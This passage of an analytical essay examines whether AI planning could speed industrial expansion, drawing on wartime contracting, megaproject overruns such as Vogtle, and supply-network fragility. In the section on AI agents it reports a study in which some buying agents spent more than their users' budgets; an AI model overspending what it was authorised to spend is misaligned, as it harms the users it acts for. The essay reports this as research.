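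Officials first tried to solve the problem under existing law. The Treasury offered to agree in advance how much of a plant's cost a firm could charge to a contract, but only if the Secretary of War or of the Navy certified that the plant would be partly or wholly useless afterwards. The secretaries "refused to certify what they could not know", according to a government lawyer quoted by Allen. Another rule let a firm deduct the loss after it had abandoned the plant, when it might have little profit left to deduct it from.

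Politics then added to the delay. The officials in charge of defence production wanted Congress to pass the five-year write-off separately, but President Roosevelt tied it to a controversial tax on excess profits. Makers of light armour plate would not start work until they knew the rate. In the 100 days to 20 August, the War Department ordered only 343 combat planes. Congress passed the package in early October, and the excess-profits tax replaced the fixed limit.

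Contract terms were one reason firms held back, but some also had so many profitable British orders that they were still not eager for American ones after October. Some preparation went ahead without contracts, because from 15 August the War Department let manufacturers buy tools and materials.

If the whole period from mid-June to early October was lost, the delay was a little under four months. A new assembly plant took an average of 31 months to reach full operation, so without the delay it would have got there about 1.1 times as fast. This is a modest gain, though a country at war might value four months highly.

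### Government-owned plants

The new tax rules reduced the manufacturers' risk but did not remove it. At a 50% tax rate, an owner who deducts the full $7 million cost of a plant saves $3.5 million in tax but still bears the other half. Many companies and banks would not accept even this reduced risk.

Curtiss-Wright refused a government loan for the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* (2026). The company would have owned the plant. The loan carried 3% interest, and the company would have repaid it only by adding $800 to the price of each engine it sold to the military.

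American Affairs attributes the refusal partly to fear that orders would stop. But under these terms the government would have borne most of the resulting loss, so the profit limit seems a better explanation. If an engine cost $10,000 to make, an 8% limit allowed a profit of $800. If the law had counted the $800 repayment as profit, the company could have earned nothing for itself.

The solution was for the government to own the plants. The Defense Plant Corporation, which the government created in August 1940, paid for factories, kept the title and leased them to private firms, usually with an option to buy after the war. The government bore the risk that a plant would become worthless, leaving the firm with the risk of running it badly. By 1945 the corporation had financed more than 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion. Under a rival scheme, firms borrowed from banks and the government repaid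 the cost over five years, but this was so complicated that Curtiss-Wright came back to the corporation in 1941.

The corporation also dealt with the machine-tool shortage, which was partly a contract problem. Many tools took six months or more to make, and some toolmakers had an 18-month backlog. Toolmakers still hesitated to expand because the government had suddenly cancelled their contracts after the First World War. The corporation placed "pool orders" that guaranteed a market and a price for tools before any factory had asked for them, and it paid 30% in advance. These orders covered nearly half of the machine tools made in the country between 1941 and 1945. Without them, toolmakers might have expanded more slowly, although nobody can say by how much.

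Better planning could have helped with aluminium, although it did not end the contract delay. In 1940 officials relied on assurances from Alcoa, the only American producer of the raw metal, that it had enough capacity. They did not recalculate the aircraft programme's needs until later, when they found a gap of at least 600 million pounds of the metal.

Bargaining then wasted more time. In June 1941 the corporation's staff were about to sign a contract with Reynolds, a new producer, when Jesse Jones, the head of its parent agency, took over and negotiated with Alcoa's chairman. His deal favoured Alcoa so heavily that it caused a political dispute. Less than 10% of the new capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. American Affairs blames Jones for the lost months, but new smelters would have taken time to build anyway.

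Even the Nazi government usually bargained with private firms. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, find that it offered them a choice of contracts for war projects instead of using force. *Public Factories* (2026) instead proposes government ownership as a remedy for shortages and traces its long history in the United States, in healthcare and agriculture as well as defence.

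### Fixed prices for German aircraft

A contract also affects how hard a supplier tries to cut costs once its factory is running. Until 1937 the German air ministry paid aircraft makers their costs plus a percentage. If the percentage was 5%, a firm that cut the cost of a plane from 100,000 marks to 80,000 would have reduced its profit from 5,000 marks to 4,000.

In spring 1937 the ministry changed to fixed prices. At a price of 105,000 marks, the same saving would have raised the firm's profit from 5,000 to 25,000, but the ministry capped profits at 10% of sales, so the firm could keep only 10,500.

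*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) examines the audited accounts of seven firms that made up about half of the industry. The accounts show that most of the improvement in productivity came before Albert Speer became armaments minister in 1942. Earlier historians had credited him with introducing fixed prices and causing a sudden jump in productivity.

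| Year | Growth in value added per worker |
|---|---|
| 1938 | 17.3% |
| 1939 | 17.3% |
| 1940 | 9.2% |
| 1941 | 6.0% |
| 1942 | 3.5% |
| 1943 | 3.7% |

Three of the firms needed an average of 100,000 working hours for each Ju 88 bomber in October 1939 and about 15,300 in August 1941. Workers came and went so quickly that managers must have done much of the learning behind this drop, for example by introducing assembly lines. Managers also had the most to gain from fixed prices, because their pay depended partly on profits.

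However, the timing doesn't prove that fixed prices caused the improvement. In 1938 the ministry also told firms to concentrate on a few types of plane, and long production runs usually reduce labour hours. Almost all American aircraft contracts paid costs plus a fixed fee, which gave firms little direct reward for saving money, yet Boeing nearly halved the hours for a B-17 airframe in a year. A later article by the same historians, *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2010), credits the growth in productivity mainly to learning by doing and to outsourcing. Fixed prices probably encouraged managers to use what they had learned, but the accounts can't separate this effect from those of the other changes.

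The ministry also weakened its own reform. In 1940 it cut Arado's prices after the fact, which reduced the company's profit from 13.5% of sales to 9%. Junkers received a new, lower price after every six batches of Ju 88s, and Budraß and colleagues suspect that the company held back some improvements until the new price had been set. This resembles the Soviet ratchet effect. A ministry with AI could have estimated each firm's costs more accurately and cut prices sooner, but then the firms would have had less reason to reduce costs.

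### Full order books and cautious expansion

Some suppliers have more orders than they can fill quickly but are expanding carefully. In December 2025 GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power stations, told investors that it expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots. That was about four years of work at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach by mid-2026. It planned to raise output by a fifth, to 24 gigawatts a year, by mid-2028.

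Turbine makers have reasons to be careful about building new factories. American demand for gas turbines collapsed after a boom around 2000. In 2017, as demand fell again, General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, which is now part of GE Vernova. A factory built to supply today's data centres might open as those orders stop. Customers now pay to reserve production slots, which moves some of the risk onto them.

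Memory-chip makers are in a similar position. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in December 2025 that the company could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from several key customers. Micron had lost nearly $6 billion in its 2023 financial year, during a chip glut. It was increasing its investment and negotiating multi-year contracts with specific commitments from customers.

Perhaps these companies could not build faster. Micron blamed a shortage of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where it makes chips, and said new ones take a long time to build. Turbine makers depend on skilled workers and a few suppliers of special castings. GE Vernova had already expanded to reach 20 gigawatts, so the planned rise to 24 understates its growth.

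But the plans also changed with the companies' expectations. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had planned to increase its turbine capacity by about 30%, but in 2025 its chief executive said the company would double it over two years instead. If the new plan is realistic, physical limits did not determine the earlier target. Both explanations are probably partly right, with caution determining how many factories a company starts and construction time determining when they open. A better test would be to offer some suppliers a guaranteed order and see whether they started building more capacity than similar firms without one.

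### What AI agents could cut

AI agents could most easily speed up the search for suppliers. An agent could ask a thousand foundries for a quotation in an afternoon, while a human buyer might telephone ten. But agents may choose badly among the replies. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which some agents bought services from others. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. A factory using such agents might choose the first foundry to reply instead of one with a suitable press.

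Agents can also negotiate. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another well over 100,000 times. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had agents buy and sell consumer goods. Stronger models got better deals, and some agents spent more than their users' budgets. Newer models probably overspend less often. But a better negotiator can win its side a larger share without speeding up the deal. These experiments also used goods or services that sellers could already provide, so they don't show whether AI bargaining would persuade a supplier to build a factory.

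AI would make contracts almost free to draft, but good organisation had already made drafting quick during the Second World War. At its best, the Defense Plant Corporation received the War Department's applications by telephone in the morning and had the contracts ready by evening. A small staff could do this because the corporation offered nearly everyone the same terms. Delays came when someone wanted different terms, as with Alcoa.

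The corporation was much worse at monitoring. Its auditors found that it did not receive current reports of what its plants produced, and after the war it could not be sure that it had got back every plant it had paid for. AI could have kept those records and compared them with deliveries. It could also write contracts that cover many more situations, for example by specifying how the price changes if aluminium becomes 10% more expensive. A buyer would then have fewer gaps to exploit, provided a court could establish what had happened.

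Forecasting is one of two other uses of AI that might matter more for new capacity. If the foundry fears a 25% chance of cancellation and the true chance is 10%, a convincing forecast would lead it to build. But a forecast doesn't reduce a real risk, and no forecaster in 1940 could have told the aircraft makers how long the emergency would last.

AI engineering could also reduce what suppliers lose when a customer cancels. Suppose AI engineers could redesign the $5 million casting line so that other customers could use it, and the foundry could sell it for $4 million instead of $1 million. Cancellation would then cost the foundry only $1 million, and the line would be worth building unless the chance of cancellation was above 50%. Flexible machines are often slower or more expensive, and a die for one pump housing would still be worth only its scrap value to anyone else. Even so, designing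 equipment that others can use may be the best way for abundant AI to make suppliers less cautious.

AI agents can't give suppliers a credible promise of future demand. A promise is credible if the buyer has the money to keep it and would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. In July 2025, for example, the US Department of Defense guaranteed MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, a minimum price for ten years. An AI agent could have drafted that guarantee in a minute, but MP Materials could rely on it only because the government backed it. An AI company that expects an industrial explosion could likewise pay for turbines and memory chips years in advance, which would probably persuade suppliers more than its forecasts would.

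## Cost and schedule overruns on large projects

Most new power stations and railways finish late or over budget, even though their owners can usually afford much better planners than a pump factory can. If construction ran late mainly because planning was scarce, these projects should do fairly well, despite their complexity.

An overrun means that a project took longer or cost more than promised, which doesn't prove that the work was slow. If a company promises a power station in four years, but such stations take six even without wasted time, the station will open two years late. An AI forecaster could prevent the overrun by predicting six years, but the station would open no sooner. For rapid industrial expansion, the overruns that matter most are those where better planning would also have shortened the work.

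### Flyvbjerg's figures

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected the results of more than 16,000 of them. The projects come from 136 countries and over 20 fields and go back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give the main results in a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club.

| Result | Share of projects |
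|---|---|
| On budget | nearly 48% |
| On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

The database is not a random sample. It includes only projects for which somebody kept both the original estimate and the final result, and the owners of failed projects may be less willing to release them. The results also depend on which projects Flyvbjerg counts. His earlier *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) says that nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget, whereas about half of the projects in the newer database did.

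The 2014 paper also reports that overruns stayed about the same for 70 years. Planners acquired computers and scheduling software during that time, so faster calculation alone has apparently not solved the problem, though projects may also have become harder to plan.

### Optimism, deliberate understatement and the critics

Flyvbjerg has two main explanations for low estimates. Planners may be sincerely too optimistic, or promoters may understate the cost to get a project approved. It is often hard to tell which explanation applies. Eurotunnel, which owned the tunnel between Britain and France, told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) puts the actual overrun at 80%.

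AI could correct honest optimism by comparing each plan with similar finished projects. It would help much less with deliberate understatement, because a promoter who wants a low estimate can ignore the forecast or leave out the data that would raise it.

Approving the projects with the lowest cost estimates can produce overruns even when the estimates are honest and unbiased. Suppose three railways would each cost $100 million, and engineers estimate them at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but a government that builds the railway with the lowest estimate will go 25% over budget. If AI narrowed the estimates to between $95 million and $105 million, the overrun would be about 5%.

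Critics dispute both the data and the explanations. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) challenges the methods and conclusions of a 2002 paper by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, which asked whether low estimates for transport projects were errors or lies. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argues that the evidence for excessive optimism comes from flawed methods. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the critics had not answered their objections.

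The size of an overrun can depend heavily on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose a government approves a $1 billion tunnel, adds stations, signs a contract for $1.3 billion and finally pays $1.4 billion. The overrun is 40% measured from the approved budget but 8% measured from the contract price. Flyvbjerg gives the overrun on Boston's Big Dig road tunnel as 275% in one paper and 220% in another, both adjusted for inflation.

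The critics are probably right that optimism and deception can't explain every overrun. AI would help with some causes much more than with others.

| Cause | Would better thinking remove it? |
|---|---|
| Unfinished design at the start | Mostly, if the owner waits for the drawings |
| Rework | Partly. AI could find errors in drawings, but workers would still make some bad welds |
| Ground conditions | Partly. AI could choose where to drill test holes, but somebody has to drill them |
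| Late parts | Partly. Earlier orders and warnings would help, but would not add capacity at the supplier |
| Changes of scope | Partly. AI could show what a change would cost, but the customer may still want it |
| Permits | Partly. Better applications would need fewer corrections, but officials still have to decide |
| Low bids made to win approval | Hardly, unless somebody else checks the bid and can reject it |

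### Why American nuclear plants became more expensive

The strongest evidence that thinking and organisation cause overruns comes from American nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compares the cost of one standard type of plant in 1976 and 1987 across 61 accounts. The reactor design stayed the same, and indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These costs include engineering, purchasing, scheduling and supervision, along with temporary buildings and payroll taxes.

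Craft workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of problems with management and the flow of work. They waited for materials and tools, crowded into the same areas, or found another trade's crew in the way. In a survey at six plants, workers attributed 27% of the unproductive time, or about 20% of all scheduled hours, to missing materials and tools. If better planning had removed this problem, productive time would have risen from 25% to 45% of scheduled hours, and the same workers could have done 1.8 times as much.

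Optimists about AI could fairly cite this large possible gain, but some of the materials were probably missing because suppliers had not made them yet. The rise in engineering costs doesn't mean that engineers were scarce. A 1988 database report listed new safety rules, constant design changes, rework and low morale among the causes. AI could have done the redesign cheaply, but workers would still have had to remove pipes they had already installed.

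A cost breakdown also can't show how much time each problem took. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models the difference between a typical American plant of the 1980s, which took 98 months to build, and a well-run one, which took 72.

| Cause | Share of extra cost | Months of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rework | 48% | 8.2 |
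| Low productivity on site | 30% | 8.4 |
| Late parts | 4% | 9.4 |
| Extra financing | 18% | – |

Late parts added little to the cost but caused the largest share of the delay. This breakdown by cause depends on assumptions, some of them based on much later projects, but the two construction times come from a historical cost database. If AI had eliminated the rework and low productivity but not the late parts, a typical plant would have taken about 81 months to build, making construction 1.2 times as fast. Matching the well-run plant would have made it 1.36 times as fast. AI might do better than the well-run plants of the 1980s, which probably had idle crews too.

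### Vogtle

Unit 3 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia was one of the first American reactors to start construction in decades, and it used a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000. Builders poured its first structural concrete in March 2013. A 2006 paper had given 42 months as the expected time from that point to commercial operation for an AP1000. Unit 3 took 124 months, and Unit 4 followed in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* puts the original budget for both units at about $14 billion and the final cost at about $32 billion.

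The project was late before the concrete was poured. Work on design changes delayed the main licence by four months in 2012, according to E&E News' *Southern's path to 'first' new reactor filled with pitfalls*. Construction then began with an incomplete design, although the licensing process assumed a finished one. The builders needed official approval for design changes, and by the end they had requested more than 180 licence amendments, or more than one a month, as Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*.

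An unfinished drawing can hold up a whole building. In a hypothetical case, an engineer finds that a pipe would run through a steel beam and moves the pipe. The regulator may have to approve the change, and the factory making that section of the building needs new drawings, so the section arrives late. Because builders of AP1000 reactors lower large sections through the open top of the building in a strict order, the next section has to wait too, as do the crews who would have connected it.

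Vogtle also had problems that a complete design would not have solved. Factories delivered faulty sections, and the United States had lost much of its experienced nuclear workforce. In Power Magazine's *What Was Learned from Building New Nuclear Reactors?*, Don Grace, the state's lead construction monitor from 2017 to 2024, adds that the industry had expected to build 14 AP1000s, but the other orders fell through and the factory making the sections closed. He also thinks the design is inherently expensive.

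AI could probably have helped most easily with paperwork. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that state monitors found thousands of incomplete inspection records, and that one monitor estimated the backlog had delayed the Vogtle reactors by several months and added about $500 million to their cost. NRIC's *Recent QA Experience from Vogtle* (2024) explains that when a record is late, workers may have to inspect or redo the job, and sometimes they can no longer reach it. Software could have detected a missing form the same day, but a delay of several months is a small part of a ten-year project.

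It is less clear that regulators caused much of the delay. The *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, concludes that regulation did not unnecessarily delay construction, but the agency was judging its own work.

Westinghouse had agreed to a fixed price, and the cost of keeping to it drove the company into bankruptcy in 2017. A fixed price gives a contractor a strong reason to estimate accurately, so Westinghouse's low estimate was probably at least partly an honest mistake. The company may also have hoped to charge extra for changes.

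China's experience gives a rough idea of how much time a known design can save. The first AP1000 there took 113 months, almost as long as Vogtle's, and its coolant pumps needed extensive redesign and retesting. Spangler and colleagues find that a second series of Chinese plants, most of them still unfinished, has reached the same construction milestones in 48% less time on average. AI could provide some of this gain in advance by completing the drawings, but engineers learned about the pumps by testing them. China had also developed its own suppliers by the second series.

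The U.S. Department of Energy recommends finishing at least 90% of the design before construction starts. Developers are reluctant to pay for this without firm orders, while buyers expect construction to begin soon after they sign. Cheap AI engineering could help a lot by letting developers finish more of the design before finding a customer.

### AI in construction planning

In November 2025 Westinghouse demonstrated a scheduling tool it had developed with Google in about six weeks. Nuclear News' *Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?* (2025) reports that the tool planned 345 tasks, such as welding and fitting pipes, in one room of an AP1000 reactor. It simulated late deliveries and absent workers, then rearranged the tasks around them. The estimated cost fell 26%, from $3.8 million to about $2.8 million.

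Construction makes up about 60% of the cost of a new AP1000, so the same saving throughout the plant would cut the total cost by about 16%. But the company ran this demonstration itself, and both costs are estimates from a simulation. Rooms also share workers. If the software sends scarce electricians to one room, another may have to wait, so the whole plant might save a smaller share than a single room does.

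The Nuclear Company, which plans to build American reactors, has agreed to pay Palantir $100 million over five years for a similar system, according to Power Magazine. World Nuclear News' *Companies partner on AI platform to speed up nuclear deployments* reports the companies' claim that the system will provide "schedule certainty" by giving crews guidance that adapts to conditions on site. The Nuclear Company only emerged publicly in 2024, so it has had little time to demonstrate that certainty on a finished reactor.

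Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer, says Microsoft's AI tools have helped it prepare permit applications faster. This is also a company claim, and it doesn't cover how long officials take to decide.

As with ShipOS, a randomised trial would be the best test of such software. An owner could compare areas of one site, but each area would need its own crew.

### When an accurate forecast changes a decision

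People warned about Vogtle long before an AI could have. In 2009, after Georgia Power's first progress report, experts on the state regulator's staff testified that the company had given an "incomplete and distorted picture of the project's costs" and was already behind on permits, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The project went ahead. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that Flyvbjerg's own team helped assess the risks of Britain's HS2 railway, but the railway's cost still doubled.

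Better forecasts sometimes change decisions. After Westinghouse's bankruptcy, Vogtle's owners raised their budget to about $26 billion, much closer to the final cost, and continued under new management. The owners of V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, had already spent more than $9 billion when they learned that finishing could take until 2023 and bring the total to $24 billion, so they abandoned it. An accurate forecast in 2009 might have saved them most of the $9 billion, but it would not have given them a working reactor any sooner.

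During a rapid expansion, cancelling a bad project early would also free its welders and engineers for better ones. Other firms might benefit even more from an accurate forecast. Suppose an aluminium company plans to open a smelter in 2017, when a new reactor is due to start powering it. If an AI correctly predicts that the reactor won't run until 2023, the company can find other power or build elsewhere. Unlike the reactor's promoter, the company has every reason to want the true date. But the forecast helps only if the builders share their records and another source of power is available.

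## Efficiency against spare capacity

A smelter can switch to another power source only if that source has power to spare. Slack is stock, time or capacity held beyond what the plan needs, and good planners usually try to reduce it. Abundant AI planning could therefore speed up expansion by using this slack, but production might then stop more easily when something went wrong.

### What the slack was doing

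Suppose the pump factory keeps 15 days' stock of bearings because deliveries can be up to 15 days late. Better AI forecasts cut the usual delays to three days, so the factory cuts its stock to three days' supply and saves $60,000 a year. Then a fire closes the bearing maker for 14 days. The old stock would have covered the closure, although it was kept only for late deliveries. With the smaller stock, the factory stands idle for 11 days and loses $1.1 million, at $100,000 a day.

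Cutting the stock may still have been sensible, because the saving exceeds the expected loss if such fires happen less than about once every 18 years. But the frequency of rare events is hard to estimate, and the $1.1 million doesn't include losses to the factory's customers.

Spare machine time works in a similar way. After a one-day breakdown, a lathe normally busy 80% of the time needs four days to clear the backlog, while one normally busy 95% of the time needs 19 days.

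Firms were removing slack long before AI. Under just-in-time production, which Toyota developed, parts arrive only when the assembly line needs them. Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, identifies about 185 American manufacturers that adopted the method and compares them with others between 1971 and 2019. After adoption, inventory fell by about 13% relative to sales, and sales rose by about 9%. Successful firms may have been more likely to adopt the method, so it may not have caused all of the increase.

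Adopters also suffered more from shortages. Their sales were 30% to 50% more sensitive than other firms' to a rise in unfilled orders relative to new orders across the economy. When bad weather struck near a supplier's headquarters, adopters' sales fell about 9% further in Ortiz's strictest comparison. In a simpler comparison, the extra fall could have been due to chance.

### Twenty inputs and two suppliers

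Suppose a product has 20 inputs, and each is on time 99% of the time. If the delays are independent, the chance that everything is on time is

0.99^20 ≈ 82%

With two independent suppliers for each input, both are late only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, so the chance rises to

0.9999^20 ≈ 99.8%

A shared cause can undo much of this improvement.

| Arrangement | Chance that all 20 inputs are on time |
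|---|---|
| One supplier for each input | 82% |
| Two independent suppliers for each | 99.8% |
| Two for each, in the same region, where a tenth of each supplier's delays hit both | 97.9% |
| Two for each, always late together | 82% |
| Two independent suppliers for each, but all 40 use software that fails 1% of the time | 98.8% |

In the third row, only a tenth of the delays have a shared cause, yet the product is held up about ten times as often as with independent suppliers. Firms can easily miss shared causes. *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (2026) notes that suppliers may share power grids, telecommunications or transport. A buyer may also be unaware that its two suppliers buy from the same foundry.

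### How supply networks can suddenly collapse

Suppliers have suppliers too. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model products that need several custom-made inputs at every stage of a long supply chain. Let *r* be the chance that a supplier can produce, and *x* the chance that its delivery then succeeds. A factory gets a part from that supplier with probability *xr*. If it has *n* possible suppliers for each of *m* inputs, the chance that it can produce is

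(1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*)^*m*

The result becomes *r* for the next stage, and so on along the chain. The on-time example is a single stage in which every supplier can produce. The table below extends it to more stages, again with 20 inputs and two suppliers per input.

| Chance that a delivery succeeds | Factories able to produce after one stage | After five stages | After eight stages |
|---|---|---|---|
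| 99% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 98% | 99.2% | 94% | 7% |
| 97% | 98% | 15% | almost none |

If every delivery becomes slightly less reliable, production therefore changes little until reliability falls below a threshold, and then nearly all production stops. In this example, the threshold for very long chains is about 98.7%. In Elliott and colleagues' own example, where each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, the share of working firms drops from more than 70% to zero.

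Real networks would probably weaken more gradually. Few products need 20 custom-made inputs at eight successive stages, and factories can buy screws and steel bar from many sellers. Stock also helps, because a factory with enough to outlast a disruption in effect starts a new chain. If every factory at the fourth stage held that much, the 7% in the table would become 96%. A planner who removed this stock because nobody had used it for years would turn the two short chains back into one long one.

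A planner for the whole network would never choose to operate near the threshold, since a little more spending on reliability would prevent a very large loss. But separate firms may end up there because each counts only its own profits. Suppose a backup furnace would cost a foundry $50,000 a year and save it $30,000 in lost sales, while saving its ten customers a total of $100,000. The foundry won't buy it, and each customer would prefer that the others pay. Firms with very reliable suppliers also have less reason to strengthen their own supply links, because they will probably get their parts anyway.

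This fragility appears in networks with intermediate productivity. In the model, firms invest enough to stay clear of the threshold when production is more profitable or reliability is cheaper. AI could help by making it cheaper to visit suppliers virtually, question odd orders and find replacements.

### Car makers in the chip shortage of 2021

Early in 2021 car makers ran short of chips as demand for cars recovered. A cold snap in Texas then shut factories owned by Infineon and NXP, two of the main makers of car chips, so a buyer that used both as a precaution could have lost both supplies at once. In March a fire stopped a plant in Japan owned by Renesas, another large supplier.

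Barrett (2021), in *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down*, reports that General Motors had cut production by 278,000 vehicles by the end of May and that Ford halved its global production in the second quarter. Toyota expected to lose production of 20,000 vehicles in Japan to chip shortages, less than 1% of a year's production there.

Toyota invented just-in-time production, but it made an exception for chips after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. It required suppliers to hold two to six months' stock, depending on how long new chips took to arrive, according to a March report in The Japan Times (2021). Toyota also built a database of its suppliers and their suppliers, which cut the time needed to locate a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Because Toyota did both, the effect of the stock can't be separated from the effect of the database by comparing Toyota with Ford and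 General Motors.

The protection did not last. Toyota made 512,765 vehicles in September 2021, 43% fewer than the 900,000 it had originally planned (The Japan Times, 2021). Toyota's *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021) attributes the cuts to a parts shortage after COVID-19 spread in Southeast Asia. Knowing within hours which supplier had closed helped little if no other supplier could make the part.

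Evidence from more firms also suggests that holding stock helps, but the evidence on using several suppliers is mixed. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) examines French firms during China's lockdown in early 2020. Domestic sales of firms that depended on Chinese inputs fell 5.5% relative to those of comparable firms. Firms with more stock coped better, but buying from several countries did not seem to help. *The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks* (Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo, 2022) finds that firms with more suppliers, or with suppliers in more places, lost less during American natural disasters between 1978 and 2017. The results may differ because a flood leaves factories elsewhere running, whereas the pandemic soon reached other countries.

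### What a planner could do with the whole network in view

An industry can become more efficient without becoming less resilient. Suppose four factories each keep 100 spare bearings, and their unexpected needs are independent. A shared reserve of 200 would protect them about equally well, because they rarely all need extra bearings at once. A planner with information from all four factories could therefore halve the stock. Samsung similarly needed fewer wafers once its planners chose where to hold them.

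Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner (2025), in *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring*, tested a different use of the whole network. They took six groups of about 1,000 firms each from tax records in Ecuador and Hungary. For each firm, they calculated the share of total production that would be lost if it failed, then averaged these shares.

The program repeatedly swapped suppliers between pairs of customers in the same industry. It kept a swap if the average loss fell, and sometimes kept one that raised the loss, to avoid getting stuck at a network that no single swap could improve. The swaps cut the average loss by 16% to 50% without reducing output or adding stock. This is good evidence that ordinary supply networks are riskier than they need to be.

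The calculation used a conventional optimiser and tax records that did not show what each firm sold. It treated suppliers in the same narrowly defined industry as interchangeable, although a pump maker may not be able to use another foundry's castings. About 55% of supply links disappear within a year, so firms could make many of the changes as they replaced suppliers. But at that pace the full improvement would probably take several years, longer than many industrial ramp-ups.

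Tests of AI agents have had less consistent results. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had agents play the beer game, which simulates the bullwhip effect. In the best arrangement, costs were up to 80% lower than for human teams. But results varied a lot between runs with identical demand, and some runs were very expensive because one agent's erratic orders disrupted the agents further along the chain. Further training and fixed limits on the agents' decisions both reduced these failures.

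An AI agent that manages only one firm may do little for the whole supply chain, because it can't use parts that suppliers have not made. *The Collaboration Paradox* (2025) describes simulated disruptions in which either every firm followed a fixed ordering rule or the manufacturer had an AI agent. In nearly all cases, the chain met only about 11% of demand with or without the agent. Since the fixed rule performed so badly, the simulation may have been too harsh to show a difference.

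### When many planners make the same mistake

Suppose 100 factories buy castings from one foundry, and in any month each has a 10% chance of wrongly expecting a shortage and doubling its order. If the mistakes are independent, about ten factories double their orders each month, and the foundry can plan for that. If all 100 use the same AI model and make the same mistake at the same time, the foundry usually gets no extra orders, but its orders double about one month in ten. Each factory is as accurate as before, so none would notice the problem from its own records.

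The same thing can happen when planners reroute orders. If a foundry burns down and 50 AI systems choose the same replacement, the first few orders may use up its spare capacity. The 99.8% calculated earlier holds only if the second supplier has room for the order.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how far copies of a model share mistakes. On 50 yes-or-no questions, the correlation between the errors of agents running the same model was about 0.68. If *N* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as

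*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand are worth only about 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent.

The result came from a small set of questions unrelated to factories, and the correlation varied from 0.59 for one family of models to 0.83 for another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that estimates of excessive agreement can almost vanish if researchers choose a different baseline. For example, two models may both get a question wrong because it is hard rather than because they had similar training.

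The remedy depends on why the models agree, though the reason makes no difference to a foundry that suddenly receives twice its usual orders. If similar training causes the shared errors, factories could use models from different developers. If the question is hard for everybody, different models may make the same mistake, and holding stock would be better protection.

### Spare capacity during a ramp

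Spare capacity is probably most useful during rapid expansion, when demand, designs and suppliers all change at once. New suppliers are likely to be late more often. If each of 20 inputs has one supplier that is on time 95% of the time, and delays are independent, all 20 arrive on time only 36% of the time. AI forecasts are also likely to be worse, because new suppliers have little delivery history.

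A second supplier may have no spare capacity. In 2021 chip factories were running at maximum capacity while demand was 17% above its 2019 level, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. A shared reserve also protects factories less when their needs rise together. If all four factories in the earlier example each need 100 extra bearings in the same week, the reserve of 200 covers half of what they need.

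During a ramp-up, however, slack takes resources away from output. Aluminium held in reserve isn't being used to build aircraft, just as the unused steel in wartime shipyards wasn't being used to build escort ships. If plant managers don't trust a central reserve, they may hoard materials, as Soviet managers did.

AI could help by choosing which reserves to keep. If a pump contains $1,000 of parts but its seals and bolts cost only $20, a month's stock of seals and bolts ties up 2% as much money as a month's stock of everything, and it prevents a missing seal from delaying an otherwise finished pump. While production is ramping up, it may be better to hold spare materials and machine time than finished parts, because a change to the housing's shape would turn a thousand spare housings into scrap, but the factory could still use spare steel plate or lathe time.

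The timing of reserves also matters. If every factory tries to raise its stock of bearings from 5 days to 15 over 50 days, orders for bearings rise by 20% during that time. Bearing makers already working at full capacity could not fill them, so some factories would get their reserves by leaving others short. Toyota had required its suppliers to hold chips well before the shortage. Many other firms seem to have moved towards larger stocks of parts and materials only afterwards (Dunn and Leibovici, 2023, *Supply Chain Disruptions and Inventory Dynamics*).
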